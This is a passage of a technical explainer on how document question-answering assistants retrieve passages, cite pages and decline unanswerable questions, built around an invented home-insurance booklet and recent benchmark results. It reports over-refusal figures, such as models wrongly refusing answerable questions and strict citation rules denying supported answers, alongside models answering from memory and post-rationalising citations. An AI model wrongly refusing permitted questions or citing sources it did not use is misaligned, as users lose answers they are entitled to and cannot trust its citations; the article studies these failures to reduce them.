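# Citations and refusals in document question-answering assistants

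## How a document assistant answers, cites and refuses

A document assistant is a question-answering system inside a commercial product, designed to answer only from a fixed set of documents, such as policies, manuals or filings, and to cite the page behind each statement. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. Companies use document assistants to answer customers' questions from product manuals and to trace figures back to financial statements. When Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, announced a citation feature, it quoted customers including Thomson Reuters, whose CoCounsel assistant links lawyers to primary sources.

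A document assistant has to cite the right page and refuse when the documents contain no answer. An invented example shows how either can go wrong. An insurer's website has an assistant that answers questions about its home-insurance booklet. File page 27 (the 27th page of the PDF) is numbered 23 in print, because four unnumbered pages come first. On that page, policyholders are required to report water damage within 14 days. The next page extends the limit to 30 days if the home was unoccupied. The assistant's files still include an older edition, in which the limit is 21 days. The booklet contains nothing about earthquakes, but the language model learned in training what terms home policies usually have for them.

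### One question through the system

A policyholder types: how long do I have to report water damage? Much of the work was over before she asked.

The insurer's software had already converted the PDF to plain text and recorded which page each passage came from. This step can fail if a scanned booklet contains only images of its pages. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for its citation feature, states that the feature cannot cite a scan with no extractable text. The software usually records the file page number, because it counts from the front of the file. It treats the printed 23 as ordinary footer text, so a policyholder who turns to page 27 of the paper booklet will find a different rule.

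Next the software cut the text into passages, the units that it stores and searches. Passages can be 100 words long, several paragraphs long, or (in Anthropic's feature) single sentences that the model can chain together. An assistant cannot cite anything smaller than a passage. If the cut falls at the page break, the 14-day rule and the 30-day exception end up in different passages, and a search can find one without the other.

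When the question arrives, the retrieval step searches the stored passages. An older method, BM25, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. A newer method turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how closely their lists align with the question's. With either method, the software keeps the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten. Here they would probably include file page 27 and the matching page of the older edition, in either order, because the score measures resemblance to the question and not which edition is in force.

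The software then combines the question, the passages and written instructions into one input for the model. The instructions tell the model to answer only from the passages, to cite them, and to say so when they contain no answer. That last instruction can make a large difference. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the model was tested without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. This was one model and one training recipe, but the instruction is easy to include.

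The model writes its answer with a pointer from each claim to a passage, and the software converts the pointer into a page number. Anthropic returns a start page and an end page, but the end page is exclusive, so "27 to 28" means page 27 alone. A developer who prints both numbers also sends the policyholder to page 28, which contains the exception for unoccupied homes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software does not guarantee a citation for every value a developer extracts from a document, so some claims can arrive without a page number.

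Before the user sees an answer, a support checker (a program or model) may score whether each passage supports the claim it is paired with. The product then shows the answer, removes any poorly supported claim, or replaces the whole reply with a refusal.

This arrangement dates from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a trained language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The method is now usually called RAG. One of the paper's experiments bears on the insurer's old edition. It tested the system on 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, asking who held each one and using an index from either year. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly with the matching index, but at most 12% with the wrong year's index. The method's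 great convenience is that replacing the index updates the answers without any retraining, but a stale document will also produce stale answers.

### Why the model can still answer from general knowledge

On one standard test, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on those questions. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, and it is one for a trivia system, but the insurer wants its assistant to refuse when the passages don't contain the answer.

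A model that is given passages still has what it learned in training, and it computes each next word from both. Researchers call what it learned in training parametric knowledge. A plainer term is general knowledge, which Microsoft uses in the settings of Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants. When an assistant shifts from the documents to general knowledge, this can be called general-knowledge drift.

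The balance between a model's memory and the supplied text is fairly erratic. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the same fact. Larger models relied more on memory. A fluent passage elaborating the false statement made every model rely more on the supplied text, though by widely varying amounts. But rewording the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points. The largest of these models is small by commercial standards, and few booklets contradict something as famous as a capital city, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to how the insurer's assistant would behave. The sensitivity to wording is more worrying, because the insurer can't control how customers word their questions.

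The booklet contains no answer to the earthquake question, and the search step makes this problem worse because a search tool returns its best-scoring passages even when none of them is any good. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deleted from a Wikipedia index every passage that could answer any of their 557 questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 then declined to answer only 1.4% of the time on average. In 37% of cases they gave the correct answer, which must have come from memory, and most of the rest were wrong. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence raised the refusal rate to 17.3%. An insurer should expect fewer correct answers from memory, since the models' training data surely included much of Wikipedia but not the booklet.

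In that experiment, irrelevant passages caused trouble as well as memory. Across all the models tested, 65% of the made-up answers copied words from one of the irrelevant passages the models were shown. An answer about earthquakes could therefore cite a page about storm damage.

Giving a model documents can make it less likely to refuse. In one test in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that drop is appropriate, because the documents did answer some of the questions. These models are old, but *HopRefusalBench* (2026) found a similar effect in a newer set that includes GPT-5.4. Adding search more often led models to answer questions they had correctly refused than to refuse questions they had failed to refuse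 before.

A product setting may not stop an assistant from using knowledge it learned in training. Copilot Studio lets the builder turn general knowledge off, but a Microsoft support article describes a customer whose assistant kept mixing learned knowledge into its answers after the customer had done so.

### What a reader takes a page citation to promise

When the policyholder sees "14 days (page 27)", she will assume that the page exists, that it supports the claim, that the assistant took the claim from it, and that it belongs to the document that governs her case. She probably won't think of these as separate assumptions.

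A model that writes page numbers as ordinary text can invent pages that don't exist. Software can prevent this almost completely by letting the model point only to stored passages and looking up the page numbers itself. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* described its citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the cited page is relevant to the claim.

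A cited passage supports a claim if a reader who had only that passage would accept the claim as stated there. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly by Google researchers, gives the standard formulation, which it calls "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement *s* is attributable to a source text *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" does not, so it has to be expanded to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A source that gives Harrison's birth date and the release date supports the expanded statement, although the reader must do a subtraction. Similarly, "You have 14 days" has to be expanded into a sentence about reporting water damage under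 this policy before anyone can check it against page 27.

A reader cannot tell from the page whether the model took the claim from it. The model might produce "14 days" because many policies in its training data use that figure, and then cite page 27 because it fits, which is known as post-rationalisation. This does the policyholder no harm while the limit is 14 days, but if the insurer shortens it to 10, the model may still answer 14.

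Human annotators can only partly tell when a model has used its own knowledge. In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators sorted the statements in 1,200 cited answers by where their content came from: 87.0% from the retrieved passages, 9.3% from earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% from general knowledge and 0.6% from the user's question. They could identify general knowledge only when the content was missing from the passages, the question and the earlier parts of the answer. If a passage contained a fact the model already knew, that fact would have counted as retrieved. The 3.1% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

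The last assumption, that the document governs the case, can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the assistant answers "21 days" and cites the older edition. The page exists and supports the claim, and the claim came from it, but the policyholder still misses her deadline by up to a week. The answer passes the test of Rashkin and colleagues, who deliberately left source quality to be measured separately. Xu and colleagues object to this omission. Their example is a statement about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script when a physics book was among the retrieved passages.

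An exception on a neighbouring page has the same effect. If the policyholder's home stood empty, the answer "14 days (page 27)" gives her the wrong limit, and nobody who reads only page 27 will notice the error. Catching such errors requires knowing which edition is in force, which clauses modify others, and what she has told the insurer about her home.

### Refusals and the two ways they go wrong

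In this setting, a refusal is a reply that the documents do not contain the answer, not the declining of a dangerous request. The insurer's assistant should refuse a question about earthquakes because its documents do not answer it. Replying that home policies usually exclude them would be a missed refusal, meaning an answer that the documents do not support. Telling the policyholder that it can find no time limit for water damage would be a false refusal, because the limit is on page 27.

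Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, turn the two errors into rates:

- false refusal rate = answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions
- missed refusal rate = unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions

An assistant that refuses everything has a missed refusal rate of 0% and a false refusal rate of 100%, so neither number means much without the other.

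Whether a question is "answerable" also depends on the text used to judge it. Muhamed and colleagues judge the model's reply against the fixed set of passages they give it, but a policyholder judges it against the whole booklet. If the search fails to find the answer on page 27, the model is right to refuse given the passages it has, but the policyholder still receives a false refusal.

Some replies decline to answer and then answer anyway, such as "The booklet does not mention earthquakes, but such policies normally exclude them." *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, points out that most benchmarks treat refusal as yes or no. It is safer to count a mixed reply like this one as a missed refusal, because the customer will probably remember the second half.

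Reducing wrongful refusals tends to increase the number of unanswerable questions the assistant tries to answer, and vice versa, because no assistant can tell directly whether the documents contain an answer. It relies on signals such as how well the passages scored in the search or how a second model rates them. Answerable questions score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. An answerable question about a pipe that burst during a holiday may match the page on unoccupied homes poorly, while the unanswerable earthquake question may match a page on cracked walls rather well. Wherever the builder sets the cut-off, the assistant will handle some questions wrongly, and a stricter cut-off makes it refuse more answerable and unanswerable questions.

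Models that miss fewer of the refusals they should make tend to wrongly refuse more answerable questions. Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates on questions with a single source document. GPT-4o, now an old model, missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but wrongly refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

The trade-off between missed and false refusals shows up more directly when one detector runs at different settings. Chandradevan and colleagues put a detector inside the search tool that could report "nothing found" instead of returning weak passages, and tuned it to allow false refusals on at most 5% of answerable questions. It caught 26% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 39% in the other. With the limit at 10%, it caught 46% and 61%. A strict language-model judge caught 61% and 71%, but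 it also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. At the 5% limit, a simpler detector that used only the search scores caught 16% and 37%, so a better detector can reduce missed refusals without raising the limit on false ones.

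## Producing citations that point to the right page

When the booklet does contain the answer, the assistant has to send the policyholder to the right page of the right edition. The insurer's software has the page number when it first reads the PDF. The text then passes through extraction, splitting, search, the model and a web page, and the number can be lost or changed at any of these steps.

### Carrying the page number from file to link

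The software should store the page number with the text at the start, so that nothing later has to guess it. For the 14-day rule, the stored record might look like this:

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Passage identifier | current-0112 | The model cites this |
| Document and edition | Home booklet, current edition | Keeps the rule apart from the older 21-day one |
| File page, first and last | 27, 27 | Opens the link |
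| Printed page | 23 | Appears in the answer |
| Position on the page | Characters 410 to 530 | Highlights the sentence |

If a booklet's printed page 23 is page 27 of the PDF, the citation's link has to open page 27, but its visible label should say 23. The software can subtract four to get the printed number. Subtracting a fixed number fails in a manual that numbers its preface in Roman numerals, starts again at 1 in each chapter, or has an unnumbered insert halfway through. A PDF can include a list of page labels, but many don't, and then the software has to read the number from each page's footer. Showing both numbers, as in "page 23 (page 27 of the PDF)", takes little space and helps readers of both the printed copy and the PDF.

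Page breaks cause trouble because text is extracted one page at a time, but a sentence can run across two pages. Suppose the reporting rule began at the foot of file page 27 and ended at the top of page 28. A program that just joined the two pages would store something like "within 14 days of 23 Home Insurance discovering the damage", with the footer in the middle of the sentence. The program should first read the printed page number from the footer, then delete the repeated headers and footers, and then join the text and keep a list of the character position where each page starts. If page 27 starts at character 52,000 and page 28 at 54,000, a passage running from 53,800 to 54,300 is on both pages.

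Overlapping passages help here too, because one of them will probably contain both the rule and its exception for unoccupied homes. But they make citations less precise, because a claim that rests on one sentence gets two page numbers unless the software also stores the position of every sentence.

A scanned booklet first needs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. If OCR misreads 14 as 11, the assistant will give the wrong limit but cite the correct page. The policyholder can catch that mistake only by opening the page.

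*ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 14 methods turn pages into usable text, using about 2,000 pages of business documents, including many insurance filings. The best methods scored around 90% for reproducing text without omissions, inventions or a scrambled order. Scores varied much more on tables and charts. Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence scored 86.0% on tables but 1.6% on charts. Most of the specialised parsing products did badly on charts, and many of them skip a chart or output only disconnected words from it. If the booklet shows its excess levels only in a bar chart, such a product gives the assistant nothing to cite, and the assistant will wrongly refuse a question about them.

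A table row such as "Escape of water, 14, 30" means nothing without its column headings, so the software should store the headings with every row or treat the table as one passage. Lost formatting can also change the meaning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a crossed-out price and its replacement appear as two valid prices. In the same way, an amended policy with "21 days" struck through and "14 days" beside it would appear to give two valid periods.

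The benchmark also tested whether a method could trace each piece of text to its place on the page, which a product must do to highlight the cited words. A piece passed only if the method found the region, labelled its type correctly and attached the right words. LlamaParse came first with 80.6% of pieces passing, but Zhang and colleagues work for the company that makes it. Azure passed 73.8%, Amazon's Textract 70.4% and Google's Document AI 61.3%. Two small general models, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed fewer than 7%, but Zhang and colleagues ran the general models on cheap settings, at roughly one cent a page. A product that cites only page numbers can mostly ignore these scores, because software that reads one page at a time already knows the page.

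New editions need the most care because they can shift page numbers. If the insurer adds a page of contents, the 14-day rule moves from file page 27 to page 28, and every record that places it on page 27 becomes wrong. The software should rebuild all the passages from the new file and give them new identifiers. It should remove the old passages from the search index but keep the old file, so that a link in last March's answer still opens the page it cited. If the old edition still governs some policies, though, the insurer has to keep both editions in the index and filter by the customer's policy before the search ranks any passages.

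### The booklet in Anthropic's citation format

Suppose the insurer sends two PDFs with the question, first the current booklet and then the older edition. In Anthropic's format, the model writes its answer in pieces, and each piece can have a list of citations. The citation for "14 days" would contain a document index of 0, a start page of 27, an end page of 28 and the words of the cited sentence.

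Documents count from 0 and pages from 1, and the last cited page is the end page minus one.

| The response gives | Pages it cites | Label to show |
|---|---|---|
| Document 0, pages 27 to 28 | File page 27 of the current booklet | Page 23 |
| Document 0, pages 27 to 29 | File pages 27 and 28 of the current booklet | Pages 23–24 |
| Document 1, pages 27 to 28 | File page 27 of the older edition | Whatever that edition prints there |

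Software can easily miscount documents and pages. The document index runs across all the messages in a conversation. If the policyholder asks a second question and the software sends two more documents, the first of them is number 2, and a program that expects it to be number 0 will not find it. The page count starts at the front of the file the insurer sends. If the software cuts out file pages 26 to 28 and sends them as a three-page PDF, the rule is on page 2, and the software has to add 25 to find its page in the booklet file.

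Many assistants send retrieved passages rather than whole files, and Anthropic's format offers two ways to do this. The insurer can send passages as ready-made blocks, which the software leaves whole, and the response then gives a block number. Or it can send each passage as a plain-text document, in which case the model can cite single sentences and the response gives character positions. Neither response contains a page number, so the insurer has to look up the page in its own records. The second way is better for a passage that crosses a page break, because the character positions show which side of the break the sentence is on. An optional field can hold background information, such as the date of the edition, which the model can read but cannot cite.

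Besides guaranteeing a valid pointer, the software copies the quoted words from the document, so the model cannot misquote them. A separate check is still needed to determine whether the quotation supports the claim. Anthropic also says its feature picks the most relevant quotations more often than a prompt asking for citations does, but it gives no figures.

Asking for answers in JSON, a rigid format that other programs can read, can make missing citations more common. Developers often want this format. According to an older version of the documentation, a request that combines citations with an enforced JSON structure fails with an error. According to the current version, a prompt that merely asks for "only JSON" goes through, but the answer may have few or no citations. Missing citations are a worse problem than an error because they are easier to overlook. Anthropic recommends asking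 for one line per field and then checking in code that each field has a value and a citation.

Other providers may count pages and quote differently, so a builder who switches should not assume that these conversions still apply. The builder can check most of this with a three-page test file that has one unusual sentence on each page and a fourth that runs across a page break. The builder asks about each sentence and checks whether the citation gives a page number or only a file name, whether the first page is numbered 0 or 1, whether the page range includes its end page, and whether the quotation matches the file exactly. If the quotation does not match, the model is probably writing it itself.

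### Citing while writing, quoting first, or matching afterwards

The system has to match each claim to a passage, whatever the citation format. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three approaches.

The model can cite while it writes, putting a passage identifier after a claim such as "14 days". This method takes a single run of the model and is the fastest.

The assistant can also select the evidence first and then write the answer from it. This ties every claim to a quotation selected before the claim was written, and finding no evidence gives the assistant a natural reason to refuse. But this method takes several runs, so it is slower and more expensive.

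In the last approach, the model writes its answer freely, then a search tool or a second model looks for matching passages. This works on any text, including answers from a system the builder can't change. But it is post-rationalisation by design, so a match is no evidence that the claim came from the passage.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with matching afterwards on four datasets. It did not test quoting first. In the table below, the first number in each pair is citation correctness, which combines the share of the response's citations that were right with the share of all correct citations that it gave. The second is coverage, the share of the known correct sources that appear in the response. "Plain" methods add an ordinary retrieval step, and "elaborate" methods add further reasoning or repeated searching.

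| Dataset | Plain, while writing | Plain, afterwards | Elaborate, while writing | Elaborate, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9 / 34.0 | 34.0 / 62.0 | 20.5 / 37.2 | 42.2 / 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 / 57.7 | 9.3 / 78.0 | 12.1 / 65.2 | 11.5 / 78.2 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 / 80.2 | 27.2 / 81.4 | 27.2 / 97.0 | 25.9 / 98.9 |
| FEVER (checking single facts) | 76.9 / 70.2 | 67.1 / 75.4 | 93.7 / 27.2 | 76.6 / 74.4 |

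Saxena and colleagues recommend matching citations afterwards for high-stakes uses and citing while writing where precision matters most. Matching afterwards has higher coverage in all eight pairs. Citing while writing scores higher on correctness in six of the eight, often by very little, and the largest gap in favour of matching afterwards comes from one pair of elaborate methods on ALCE. Human graders judged 78% of the answers with citations matched afterwards to be fully backed by their sources, against 69% of those with citations added during writing. They also found invented or out-of-collection citations in 37% of the answers matched afterwards and 41% of the others.

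Those rates are dreadful for both approaches, but products shouldn't expect results this bad, since nearly all the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. One result also looks wrong. On ALCE, matching afterwards without retrieval scored 88.1 for correctness, more than double the best method with retrieval, and the paper does not explain why. The firmest finding is the effect of retrieval. On FEVER, adding it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27.2 to 76.9, a bigger change than any from choosing one approach over the other.

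A hybrid may work better than either. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had models follow every claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation. They tried three ways of getting the quotation right:

- The prompt simply asks for it.
- Software restricts the model, so that while it is quoting it can only produce words that continue a real stretch of the document.
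- The model quotes freely, and software then replaces a slightly wrong quotation with the most similar stretch of the cited document.

The last method measures similarity as the number of words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, and a cut-off of 0.7 worked best. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the score for quoting the right evidence on a set of general-knowledge questions was 12.8 out of 100 with the prompt alone, 55.1 with restricted writing and 61.9 with the repair. On biomedical questions, the scores were 6.2, 17.4 and 24.2. But with Gemma-3-12B, the other model tested, the repair lowered the biomedical score from 28.8 to 20.9.

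Naming the right document was much easier than quoting the right part of it, but the general-knowledge questions came with fewer than two documents each on average, which left few chances to name the wrong one. Software should therefore use a model's quotation as a search key, find the matching words in the document, and show those to the reader.

Yeginbergen and colleagues also found that 81.8% of the citations on the biomedical set went to the first two of five documents. If an insurer's search ranks the older edition first, this bias will favour the 21-day rule. Models cited least on yes/no questions, which they tend to answer directly, bringing in sources later or not at all. Policyholders surely ask many questions of this kind, such as "Am I covered if a pipe bursts?"

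Strict citation formats can also cause false refusals. When a model failed to produce a valid citation after three retries, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents. On the general-knowledge set, the retries failed about 40% of the time. Some of those documents may have had no quotable evidence, but others probably did, and in those cases the formatting rule would deny a policyholder an answer that the documents supported.

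Both of these comparisons used small models, and larger ones cite far better as they write. Buchmann and Gurevych gave 18 models questions with 20 source passages each and asked for passage numbers. They scored citations only for correctly answered questions, so that a wrong answer did not count as a citation failure. GPT-5.2 cited the right passage every time when a single passage held the answer, and 87.0% of the needed passages when the answer depended on a chain of two to four. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 41.4% on one of the single-passage sets.

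The usual failure was citing too little. For example, answering when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo requires two passages, one that names Kinshasa as the capital and another that dates a coup there. If a model cites only the second, its answer is correct but the reader cannot fully check it. In the insurer's case, the same failure would be an answer that applies the 30-day exception and cites page 28 but not the general rule on page 27.

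Matching answers to evidence afterwards works less well on these same questions. Buchmann and Gurevych gave two search tools the question and the correct answer, and had them find the evidence. On the chained questions, a word-matching search found 48.7% of the passages and a search based on meaning found 70.4%, both well below GPT-5.2. Word matching also did poorly on yes/no questions, at 68.3%, because the word "yes" doesn't help locate the right passage.

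Citing passage identifiers while writing is a sensible default for an assistant built on a strong current model. Any uncited claims can be matched to passages afterwards. Buchmann and Gurevych found a similar mixture helpful in six open models. They combined each model's own citations with search scores and a measure of which passages the model had drawn on most while writing, which improved citations by at least 5% in relative terms.

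### When the model has to find the page itself

Everything so far assumes that the page each piece of text came from is known. A model that receives images of pages has to identify the page and region itself, which is much harder.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on this task in *CiteVQA*. Their benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging about 41 pages each. About half the questions concern one document, and the rest come with several. The models saw the pages and had to return each piece of evidence with a page number and the corners of a box around a whole paragraph, table, image or note. The prompt included instructions to count pages from 1 and ignore the printed numbers, which is the file-page convention.

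Software built the questions and the answer key. An AI agent collected related evidence from the documents, and another model wrote questions from templates based on real ones. A filter removed questions that a model could answer without any document. The software then hid one element of the evidence at a time and marked it as crucial if a strong model could no longer answer. Human experts audited 200 of the results and rated the quality of the evidence 4.91 out of 5.

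A judging model graded each answer from 0 to 5 and separately graded how well the cited regions supported it. The benchmark's joint score is the share of questions on which

- the answer's grade is at least 4, and
- either the support grade is at least 4, or the model's boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements.

A box matches an element if the area they share is at least half the area they cover together. The table gives the results for seven of the models. Its last column is the average share of the crucial pages that each model cited.

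| Model | Answer score | Joint score | Crucial pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 31.1% |

The answer score is an average grade multiplied by 20, while the joint score is a pass rate, so the 28-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores doesn't mean that it cited the wrong place for 28% of its questions. If every answer earned a 4 and every citation were good, the answer score would be 80 and the joint score 100. If three answers in four earned a 5 and the fourth a 3, the answer score would be 90, but the joint score could not exceed 75 even with perfect citations.

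Depending on the model, between 34.8% and 51.7% of the failures were acceptable answers that cited the wrong page or the wrong element. The wrong-page group includes answers with no box. Only 1% to 5% of failures came from a badly drawn box around the right element, and the rest were wrong answers. GPT-5.4 failed 41% of the questions. If its failures followed the same pattern, it gave an acceptable answer with evidence from the wrong place on roughly 14% to 21% of all questions, which is far too many for an insurer.

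For example, when asked about hourly rates in the optional extension years of a contract, GPT-5.4 gave the right rates, starting at $170 for a technical lead, but its citation box surrounded a different pricing table, where that rate was $145. A client who followed the citation would conclude that the answer was wrong.

The comparison between models is not entirely fair. Gemini read the PDFs directly and GPT-5.4 saw full-size page images, but most of the open models saw reduced ones. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its joint score from 22.5 to 11.8. Lower resolution evidently hurts locating evidence more than answering. But it can't be the only cause of low joint scores, since Qwen3.6-Plus saw full-size pages and had a joint score of only 17.5.

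The joint score rose from 33.7 with GPT-5.2 to 59.0 with GPT-5.4, and the leading models in this test already have successors that are probably better still. A builder should rerun a test like this on the insurer's own documents before relying on any of these numbers.

Extra pages make the task harder. In *AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for citing the right pages fell from 53.9 to 28.3 when it received the top 20 search results at once instead of the top 10. GPT-5.1's score fell less, from 50.7 to 45.6. The study used 1,175 of the CiteVQA questions but added a search step and used different scoring, so these figures are not comparable with the joint scores.

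Their remedy gives each page to a separate copy of the model. Each copy decides whether its page is relevant and marks the evidence, and a lead model writes the answer from what they return. The page score rose to 57.8 for Claude and 58.2 for GPT-5.1, but the boxes drawn around the evidence did not always improve. For Claude, their overlap with the correct regions fell from 14.9% to 8.1%. In a further test on three small open models, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of irrelevant pages from 2 to 32. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.6 points when a model saw all the pages together and 1.9 points when each copy saw one page, although the one-page system had also been specially trained.

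This design also helps with page citations because the software records which page each copy received, so no model has to report a page number.

Finding the right region is difficult even when the model doesn't have to find the page. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti et al., 2026) tested this on single-page questions. Models either answered the question and drew a box around the region, or were given the correct answer and only drew the box. Averaged over the seven test sets, Qwen3-VL-32B's box score was about 40 out of 100 when it did both and 47 when it only drew the box. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 15 and 29. Drawing the box after the answer was known therefore helped these two untrained models, but in practice they would have to work from their own answers, some of which would be wrong.

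After De Grandis and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on their data, it scored about 66 when it answered and located the evidence together, and 52 when it located the evidence afterwards. The same automatic method produced both the training and test labels, by hiding each element in turn and measuring how much less likely the answer became. Part of the gain from training may therefore come from learning that method's quirks.

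### Choosing who names the page

Wherever the software can extract text, code should look up the page from the passage identifier. This covers ordinary PDFs, scans after OCR, and tables that the parser has read correctly. The model then only has to choose the passage, and the lookup avoids errors from miscounting pages. When GPT-5.2 could name an identifier, it cited the right passage in every single-passage question it answered correctly, but it cited only 69.3% of the crucial pages in CiteVQA. This difference overstates the benefit of identifiers, because the CiteVQA questions are harder, often need several pieces of evidence, and have their citations scored even when the answer is wrong.

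Using identifiers is also safer than searching for the model's quotation. The exception for unoccupied homes may appear in identical words in both editions, or in a summary at the front as well as on page 28, and then you can't tell from the quotation alone which passage the assistant used.

For charts, diagrams and badly scanned forms, the model has to look at the page, but it still rarely needs to give the page number. The software can show the model one page at a time, at full resolution, and attach the page number to each result. If the evidence is spread over several pages, a second step can combine the results.

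The model has to supply the page number only when it must view many pages together and nothing else records where it looked. In that case, the builder should ask for a short quotation with each page number and have code search for it. If the quotation is on the stated page, the code can keep the number. If it appears on exactly one other page, the code can correct the number. If it appears nowhere, or on several other pages, the product should withhold the citation until something else confirms it. Because a box around the wrong table is worse than no box, the product should link to the whole page without a highlight unless the boxes have proved accurate on the insurer's own documents.

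## Checking a citation against the page it names

A citation can name a real page of the right edition that doesn't support the claim. In *CITECHECK*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) had annotators check the output of an industrial Chinese-language question-answering system, and about 9% of its cited statements lacked full support from the documents they cited. The insurer can catch some of these failures before the policyholder sees them. It should run the checks that need the least computing first, because it doesn't need a language model to reject a citation that fails a simple lookup.

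### Checks that need no model

The software first looks up the passage identifier. The passage must exist, be among those the software sent with this question, and come from the edition that governs the policy. If the model cites a real passage that it did not receive with this question, it probably took the identifier from earlier in the conversation or guessed it.

A claim with no citation also fails this check. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same rule, counting such claims as unsupported without running a model on them. The failure concerns only the citation, and the booklet may well contain the claim.

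If the model wrote its own quotation, the software searches the passage for those words. An exact search will reject many accurate quotations because text extracted from PDFs is messy.

| Extracted text | Model's quotation | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| "notifi-" at the end of a line, "cation" on the next | notification | Remove hyphens and line breaks between letters, in both texts |
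| "fire" with the f and i stored as one joined character (a ligature) | fire | Replace the ligature with separate letters |
| "14 days" with two spaces or a line break in it | 14 days | Treat any run of spacing as one space |

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, defines a conversion called NFKC that separates ligatures and turns unusual spaces into ordinary ones. But it also turns raised digits into normal ones, so "14" followed by footnote marker 1 becomes "141". The software should delete footnote markers first. It should also keep hyphens between digits, or "14-30 days" becomes "1430 days". It should make all these changes in a temporary copy so that the reader sees the original words.

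Quotations with gaps are risky because the omission can reverse the meaning. For example, "We cover ... damage from gradual leaks" matches the sentence "We cover sudden bursts but not damage from gradual leaks". Accepting only continuous quotations is safer.

The software next checks numbers, dates, units and negations, because a wrong claim can change these while keeping nearly all of the passage's words. It searches the passage for each number in the claim, together with its unit. It should treat "two weeks" and "14 days" as equal, but not "14 days" and "14 working days". A date such as 03/04/2026 needs a known convention, because it means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. To check negation, the software can compare words such as "not", "unless", "except" and "excluding" in the claim and the passage.

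Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the page supports the claim. If a page mentions both 14 and 30 days, a claim with either number will match, even if it uses the wrong one. The checks also flag some supported claims, because a claim may say "not covered" where the page says "excluded", or give a number that the reader has to calculate from the page. A claim that fails should therefore go to a stronger checker rather than be rejected outright.

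*R2VC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that combines word and number matching with a model that judges whether the source supports a statement. In its formula, the model's support score has a weight of 0.6, while poor matching can subtract at most 0.1. That penalty seems too small for an insurer. If the model misses a wrong deadline, the statement may still pass, so a number mismatch should trigger a closer look whatever the total score.

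Software can check claims about figures in financial filings by doing the arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes a system called VeriFin that looks up the filed figures and passes the claim to a solver, a program that tests whether mathematical statements are consistent. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Few sentences in an insurance booklet can be checked with arithmetic.

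### Splitting the answer into claims

The software needs a support checker to test whether the passage supports the whole claim, and a way to determine what counts as one claim. Suppose the assistant replies, "Happy to help! You have 14 days to report water damage, and it has to be in writing. The limit is longer if nobody was living there."

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model work through each sentence in three steps:

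1. Find the part that someone could check. "Happy to help!" has none.
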